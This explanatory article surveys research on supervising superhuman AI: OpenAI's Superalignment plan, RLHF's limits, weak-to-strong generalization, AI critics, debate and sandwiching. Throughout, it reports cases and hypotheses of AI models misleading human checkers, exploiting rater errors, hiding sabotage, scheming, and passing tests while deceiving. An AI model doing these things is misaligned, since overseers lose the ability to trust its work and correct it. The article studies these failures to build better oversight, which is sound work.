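# Research on controlling superintelligent AI, and why companies struggle to staff and fund it

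## Why supervising systems smarter than people is a research problem

Superintelligence control research studies how people could direct AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and no company has yet released one. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The standard way of aligning a system depends on people being able to judge what it produces, but a superintelligent system would, almost by definition, produce work that people cannot judge unaided.

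Much of this research happens at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. It needs skilled staff and compute, the processing power used to train, run and study models, usually counted in chip-hours. Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able rather than safer, draws on the same staff and compute. The best-known statement of the problem is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a research team that lasted ten months. The company wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system, and that its existing methods would not scale up to one.

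### How human feedback trains a model, and where it fails

The main existing method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. A language model begins as a predictor of the next word in internet text, and predicting text is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI narrowed the difference. They hired 40 contractors, collected human-written example answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The feedback stage then went as follows:

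1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Contractors rank the answers from best to worst.
3. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. It turns any prompt and answer into a single number.
4. The researchers adjust the original model, over many rounds, towards answers that get a high number.

The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The final step used 31,000 more prompts without human labels, because the reward model replaced the contractors' rankings. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

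Training raises the score that a reward model gives to an AI model's answers. The AI model gets better at its task only while this score tracks both the verdicts of human raters, who have limited time, and whether the answers are really correct. If raters make systematic mistakes, the reward model copies them, and training then favours answers that exploit those mistakes.

A long program can run and pass the obvious tests even though one of its functions leaves an opening for an attacker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team, uses a case like this in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a rater asked whether the code hides a backdoor would not know. The rating then does not depend on whether the flaw is there, so the model gets the same reward either way.

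*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to pass people's checks makes errors in short programs harder for people to catch. The researchers used a coding model with 7 billion parameters and hard programming problems, each with about 34 tests that determine whether a solution is correct. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. After training, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The share of wrong programs they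 accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The faulty programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students resorted to writing tests, and some faulty programs passed every test they wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less, which suggests the rating signal was the cause. The models were small, the raters were hurried, and in the programming case training used two tests in place of human ratings. But a parallel experiment on reading comprehension used reward models built from real human judgements, and acceptance of wrong answers rose even more, in one version from 41.0% to 65.1%.

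Hiring more skilled people to rate AI output only delays the problem. By Aschenbrenner's account, pay for human labelling has risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions. Even with no time limit, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors in an experiment cited by Casper and colleagues' *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The paper classes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental limit of training on human feedback, while it calls some other flaws tractable. Companies have meanwhile moved towards replacing human feedback with feedback from AI systems, which, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), further weakens human ratings as a corrective.

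### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI proposed using AI to help with the checking and then with the research itself. Its goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher. The company would run it on large amounts of compute and have it work out how to align stronger systems. Jan Leike led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he expected to hand over the work one kind of task at a time, until the system did 99% or 99.9% of it. OpenAI planned to make the system trustworthy enough for this by training it, validating it and stress-testing the whole process.

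Training needs a signal for work that people cannot rate well. Part of the answer was scalable oversight, a family of methods that help supervisors judge work they could not judge alone, usually by using AI. For the flawed program, a second model writes a critique pointing to the bad function, and the rater only has to confirm the fault. This works if checking work is easier than producing it. Leike thought it was, and compared it to peer review, which takes far less effort than the research under review. The rest of the training signal would come from tasks that people can judge, in the hope that good behaviour carries over to tasks they cannot. This requires the model to learn what its supervisors meant, not just what looked good to them.

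Filan suggested that the assistant might learn to write critiques that only sound right, and that the person relying on it would gradually come to accept them. Leike accepted the concern and said that experiments would have to measure how large the effect is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Breaking such a task into parts may just produce smaller judgement calls on which experts still disagree.

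Validation meant automatically searching for bad behaviour, and for bad signs inside the model using interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. It depends on a hidden bad aim leaving some trace that the available tools can find, and on keeping the tests out of training. Leike wanted the tests to be an independent signal, so developers could not select models for passing them.

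OpenAI planned to stress-test the process by deliberately training models to have a known bad goal or habit, then checking whether its methods caught them. Leike suggested harmless stand-in goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. This approach assumes that deliberate misalignment resembles the kind that arises by accident, and Wen and colleagues found a case where it does not. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

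The next step is supervising stronger systems, which Bowkis and colleagues describe as a chain. Agent 0 helps people estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. For this to work, Agent 0 must be honest, each increase in ability must be small, and each estimate must be accurate. Small error rates add up: if each handover had an independent 95% chance of being sound, ten in a row would all be sound only about 60% of the time. The evidence at each step may also be weaker than it looks, since ten papers by the same AI system can share one mistaken assumption. In most sciences later failures expose such mistakes, but here that failure could be the release of a dangerous system.

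### Product safety is a different budget line

OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its efforts to make current products safe. Product safety includes filters for harmful content, measures against misuse, and work on bias. It mostly concerns failures that people can see. If a chatbot helps a user plan a burglary, a reviewer can read the conversation, and engineers can change the model and test it again. Long-term alignment research concerns failures that a reviewer would not recognise, in systems that do not exist yet.

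The border between them moves. For example, RLHF began as alignment research and became the technique that made chatbots worth paying for. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, the work of aligning current models spread across OpenAI and came to involve probably more than a hundred people, while his own team had about 20. He also hoped his team's methods would be useful on the next GPT model, which would show whether they worked at all.

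A single figure for "safety" in a company's budget is therefore not very informative, since most of it can go to work that the company would fund anyway because customers notice the results. Long-term research has no customers yet, and its progress is harder to show. Bowkis and colleagues note that capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, whereas alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed system would act against its developers' intentions, which they cannot observe directly.

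A well-behaved product does not settle whether superintelligence would be safe. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues that making a model friendly is separate from making superintelligence safe to build. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models pretty well aligned but says he remains very worried about later ones.

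### Two doubts about the whole enterprise

Perhaps nobody can study this problem before superintelligence exists. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. Hubinger explains that the approximation may be poor because an overseer can read what a weaker system did, establish the truth and correct it, but has no such ground truth with a smarter one. In late 2025 he judged that the field had not really met that situation yet. Models have become much more capable since, but in May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues wrote that researchers could still reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

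Researchers can recreate the problem at a smaller scale, with a supervisor who does not know the right answer and an experimenter who does. They can put a weak model in charge of a strong one, or ask non-specialists, with AI help, to judge specialist work that experts have already marked. Leike favoured planting a subtle flaw in good work and counting how often supervisors find it with and without assistance, a method that works however hard the task is. Such experiments give the field something to measure now, which answers the claim that research must wait. They cannot by themselves show whether their results hold for systems far beyond human ability.

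Others, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think the problem is too hard for any plan of this kind. Their book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They object to the idea of an automated researcher because a merely human-level system would be as stuck as human researchers are, while a system brilliant enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust until someone had already solved it. In *OpenAI launches Superalignment taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment but could not see how the plan made the hard parts easier.

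Leike answers that people never have to align a superintelligence directly. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he had moved to Anthropic, he says they need a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research. They could still read its work because it is in their own field. If people could solve the rest, so could many copies of that model. He had told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan succeeding at 85%, up from 60% a year earlier, though he was recruiting for it at the time. The philosopher Will MacAskill likewise expects a period in which large amounts of AI labour can help align each next generation. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* quotes him to disagree with him.

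The dispute is largely about whether there will be a period when AI systems are good enough to advance the research but still weak enough for people to check, and how long it will last. Neither side has proved its case. Lawfare's review of the book counts the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Leike concedes that his colleagues made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear marking criteria, and alignment research is such a task. He also thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, has begun and may leave little time. Hubinger supports handing research to AI systems but wants people to keep working on the hard parts, partly because they may have to solve some of them before they can trust the automated researcher.

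## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. The paper studies the supervision problem by analogy, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The small model, or teacher, labels a set of questions and gets some wrong. The researchers then train the large model, or student, on those labels.

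Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. This could happen even though training rewards the strong model for matching the labels, mistakes included, because a large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, the initial stage in which it predicts text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked. If so, training only has to get the model to use that knowledge, and even a poor supervisor's labels might be enough.

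### Three training runs and one number

For each task, Burns and colleagues compared three training runs:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task at its best.

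The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the scores are 60, 75 and 90, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. Each experiment needs no human raters and produces a single number, so it is quick to repeat. This also made the problem convenient to give to AI agents later.

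The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The researchers tested them in three settings. For the language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, a model had to find the best first move. The third setting was reward modelling, the step of RLHF in which a model learns to predict human preferences, and it used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

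| Setting | PGR with plain training | PGR with the confidence loss | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student; about half for a typical GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 | Nearly 80% for the largest gaps | Small gains from bootstrapping |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | Not reported | Bootstrapping helps, most of all with large students |
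| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Did not work | Extra text prediction on the conversations adds 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, though there had been no good reason to assume they would. The weakest results were in reward modelling, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The chess results were also concerning. For a given teacher, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew, and some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

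In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. This resembles the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It worked better in chess than having the smallest model label data for the largest directly, but it made no difference in reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when the student was first trained to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without seeing which answers people had preferred. This seems to make the relevant concepts easier to bring out in later training.

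### How the student overrules its teacher

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Here it measures how far the student's answer is from a target, and in plain training that target is the teacher's label. The auxiliary confidence loss changes the target by mixing in the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's rounded answer

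The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the teacher gives a 0.3 probability that an answer is right and the student gives 0.8, plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. Early in training, with α at 0.1, the target is 0.37, so the student is still pulled towards the teacher's answer. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its own answer and gives it a slightly higher probability.

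This formula reinforces a student's confident mistakes as much as its confident correct answers, so it helps only when the student's judgement is better than the teacher's. The results fit this explanation, since the method helped most when the student was far larger than the teacher and did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

The confidence loss also reduced copying of the teacher's errors. In plain training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR in plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so this isn't a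 usable method, but it measures how much accuracy the students lost by training past it.

The confidence loss uses a cutoff for rounding that depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be yes, which the researchers considered practical only for questions with few possible answers. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement of the paper, acknowledged that the method failed on ChatGPT preference data. Research proposals and long programs, which people would most want to supervise, fit a yes-or-no format even less well.

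### Errors that a student can learn

Burns and colleagues named two main ways their analogy might make the results look too good. One is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If such a model is trained on human labels, it might give the answer a human would give instead of using its better knowledge. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did.

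The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", which made the teacher trivial to copy. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that the main result depends on the teacher being hard to imitate.

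A student can learn very different things from two equally accurate sets of labels. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the errors have no pattern for the student to learn, and with enough data it learns the correct rule. If the teacher instead gets every long question wrong, the student can learn to get them wrong too. When Burns and colleagues built teachers from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the teachers' errors exactly, the student improved on them very little.

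*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes a simple class of students, linear models judged by squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other because the teachers make different kinds of mistakes.

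*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its statistical framework, that training on systematically biased weak labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels are used. Wen and colleagues' experiment with faulty programs suggests that human judgement is likely to be biased in this way.

Real data can also be biased. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of medical labels that are skewed towards certain patient groups or imaging devices. It proposes training the student on the weak labels, then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss function without the selection step and found no improvement. Like the confidence loss, this method relies on the student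 being more confident when it is right, but a student that has learned a bias may be confident for the wrong reason.

### What pretraining contributes

The other main caveat is that many of the test questions, or questions much like them, had probably appeared in the student's pretraining text along with people's answers. A superintelligence might know things that no person has written down, and weak labels might not bring out that knowledge as easily.

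Burns and colleagues made a partial check with image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Their PGRs were about 58% and 42%. So the effect does not require a model to have seen the answers in pretraining, at least when the task is recognising ordinary objects.

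Later work has made the role of pretraining clearer. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 versions of one language model saved during pretraining, and 317 of another. They trained each version on labels from a model with about a seventh as many parameters, using human and AI judgements of which answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did not outperform the smaller model that supplied their labels. Versions with more pretraining did, and then their scores levelled off.

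The researchers could largely predict how well the students would do by testing how well a simple linear classifier read the concept in question from the model's internal activity. On one combination of model and dataset, this test accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. They explain this with a mathematical model in which pretraining places the student close enough to the right solution for imperfect labels to guide it there, whereas noise keeps a student with a random start from finding it. Their claim that pretraining is essential applies to language models, and they accept that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without it in some specific settings. Their experiments covered only reward modelling.

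*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a compatible theoretical account in which training on weak labels brings out features the student learned in pretraining, while the student keeps related abilities its specialised teacher never had.

It therefore matters which concept the labels bring out. If a model already represents "this program is safe" clearly, weak labels might be enough to bring that concept out. But the model may represent "a human reviewer would call this program safe" just as clearly, and human reviewers' labels fit that second concept perfectly. Burns and colleagues hoped that the concepts people care about would be natural to future models, and listed this among the assumptions that still needed testing.

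### Newer methods and their gains

One line of work removes bad labels before training begins. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the teacher's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. They train a small network on questions with known answers to predict from this activity whether the teacher is right. They then use the network to score the teacher's labels on a different dataset and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones.

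On general-knowledge questions, students trained this way got 93% to 114% of the improvement that correct labels would have given. On mathematics problems, the range was 89% to 93%. In one mathematics case, the teacher solved 4.3% of the test problems, yet its filtered answers helped raise a larger student's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% with correct labels. Both ranges measure improvement from the untrained student's score, while PGR measures it from the teacher's, so they are not comparable with the 2023 figures.

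The filter needs some correct labels from a related dataset, and it became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different type of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. With a superintelligence, people would have to train the filter on problems they can check and then rely on it for ones they can't. Working out how far the filter transfers is much the same problem as the one it is meant to solve.

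Imitating a weaker teacher can make a strong model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition to imitate a smaller model that scored 51.3%, and the larger model's score fell to about 50%. So they passed on only what reinforcement learning had changed in the smaller model. If that training had doubled the small model's probability of choosing a particular next word, the large model received a bonus for choosing it, and if the training had halved the probability, the large model received an equal penalty. The large model scored 63.1% with this method.

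A different student, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight chips. The method mainly saves compute. It shows that a weaker model can pass a useful training signal to a stronger one, but someone still had to know the right answers, because the weaker model was originally trained on problems with checkable answers.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits of this approach to the quality of the weak model and to training the strong model on its labels for too long. Other methods, such as debate and critique, try to improve the labels instead, and Burns and colleagues saw the two approaches as complementary.

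### What a high PGR would say about superintelligence

A high PGR on many kinds of tasks would be good evidence that flawed supervision can bring out most of what a model knows. This evidence would be more useful for the July 2023 plan than for direct control of a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues assumed that the first automated alignment researcher would be only moderately superhuman. For illustration, they suggested the gap might be no more than a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. Their experiments covered gaps of that size, but all the models were weaker than people in many ways.

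A student can also get a high PGR when it hardly needed the labels. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' comparisons, the teacher scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4% and the student trained on correct labels 87.0%, so the untrained student already had a PGR of 0.78. Burns and colleagues also found that, on many language tasks, a few worked examples in the prompt could bring their largest models close to the performance they reached with full training. PGR is therefore of little use for measuring supervision on tasks that a model already does well from a prompt alone.

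A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. If the weak score is 60 and the ceiling is 90, a PGR of 0.8 means a score of 84, so the student is wrong 16 times in 100. That may be fine for sorting reviews by sentiment, but it matters more in a reward model, because another model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train anything against them, and they left open whether the results would hold if they did.

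For work that nobody can check, PGR cannot be calculated at all, since both the scores and the ceiling require correct answers. Theorists have looked for a substitute in the disagreement between student and teacher, which they call misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic relationship, which goes back to work by Moses Charikar and colleagues:

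student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

When the remainder ε is small, a student that disagrees with its teacher must be better than the teacher by at least the amount of the disagreement. But such results often assume that the student can represent the true answer, and a student could disagree just as much for bad reasons. Li and Cai constructed two situations that look identical without correct labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data, yet a given teacher helps the student in one and harms it in the other. A limited number of correct labels is enough to distinguish them, so people would need to know the truth in at least some cases.

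The approach also assumes that the pretrained model is not already deceptive. Burns and colleagues explicitly assumed that the base model is highly intelligent but has no long-term goals of its own, and that training could then draw out its knowledge. If that assumption fails, a model could correctly answer every question with a known answer, reach a PGR of 1, and still mislead people on the questions where they depend on it.

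## Using AI to help people judge AI work

Scalable oversight aims to improve the flawed supervisor labels that the weak-to-strong experiments took as given. In critique, a model points out faults in an answer for a human judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that someone can check. The verdicts can then serve as rewards in training.

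### Critique

OpenAI's Superalignment team tried critique on computer code, using a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it in four steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, hides a subtle bug in it and writes down what the bug is.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the code, each quoting passages and commenting on them.
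3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates the critiques.
4. The researchers use the ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

Planting a bug lets contractors know what a good critique should catch. Without a planted bug, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained on their ratings performed worse.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself.

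The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that the critic had faulted.

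CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Because of the cost, the researchers did not train a coding model on critic-assisted ratings. They warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

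### Debate

A judge can miss flaws in a critique, so *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the other side reply. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, users need only the opening answer, because training has favoured answers that survive a challenge.

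In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places. All possible arguments form an enormous tree, and the two opponents choose the one branch that the debate follows.

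The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question, but they supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation is needed to solve problems. In the analogy, they replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

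| Procedure | Formula | Class of questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One model answers and the judge checks | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One model answers and another replies | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

Here ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y". The third row therefore describes questions on which one debater has an opening statement that no reply can defeat. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

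Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime, so it cannot check her total. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

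The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misapplies its own rule. Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which six pixels to reveal.

### Decomposition and the flaw nobody can find

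The prime-counting debate works by breaking a question into parts, which people can also do without a debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version of this called factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. It combines the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it. The trained model can then help with the parts of still harder questions.

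Debate adds a way to choose which part to examine. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer disputes what one function returns for one input. The first model traces the function to a library call, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

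Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They had found ways to counter evasive and ambiguous answers, but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a wrong conclusion that contain a flaw neither debater can locate.

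For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which are much harder to find. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors in two, and say that neither half contains one. The opponent knows that this is false but cannot say which half contains a factor without factoring the number. A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments small enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments.

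Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing what each debater has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. He does not have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, and can say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice earns rewards for correctly identifying the direction of Bob's errors, in proportion to their size.

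Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his error falls to about 6 points. Under the older rules, Bob lost if he could not find the flaw in Alice's argument. Now Alice has to find a flaw in his probabilities, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

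But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many steps a little. The theorem protects an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Here ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps has a ρ of 20, so 1% doubt about each step can become 20% doubt about the conclusion. When two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of only 4, because it can still be true if some of the studies are bad.

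An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim but 1/160,000 for an argument with 20 necessary steps at each level. Noise in real training could easily hide a reward that small. The protocol also assumes that human judgement is right at the last step. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

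### Testing with people who know less than the model

To test such methods on current models, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results.

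In a first trial, non-experts chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to help them answer two kinds of questions. Some were specialised exam questions, and others were about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. Researchers checked the answers against existing answer keys instead of asking experts to judge them.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
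| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. But the results cover only four people per task, after the researchers removed one from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but a real supervisor would not. Even with this feedback, when their combined vote on an exam question indicated 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

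### What a second model adds for the judge

AI judges make larger experiments affordable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

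Debate had more trouble beating a judge who answered alone. It helped when the debaters could quote from an article the judge had not seen, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. This suggests that debate's early successes came partly from passing on information, not from exposing bad reasoning. Debate did, however, make the judge much better at noticing when an AI had chosen to argue for a wrong answer. When a consultant chose its own answer and had no opponent, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong.

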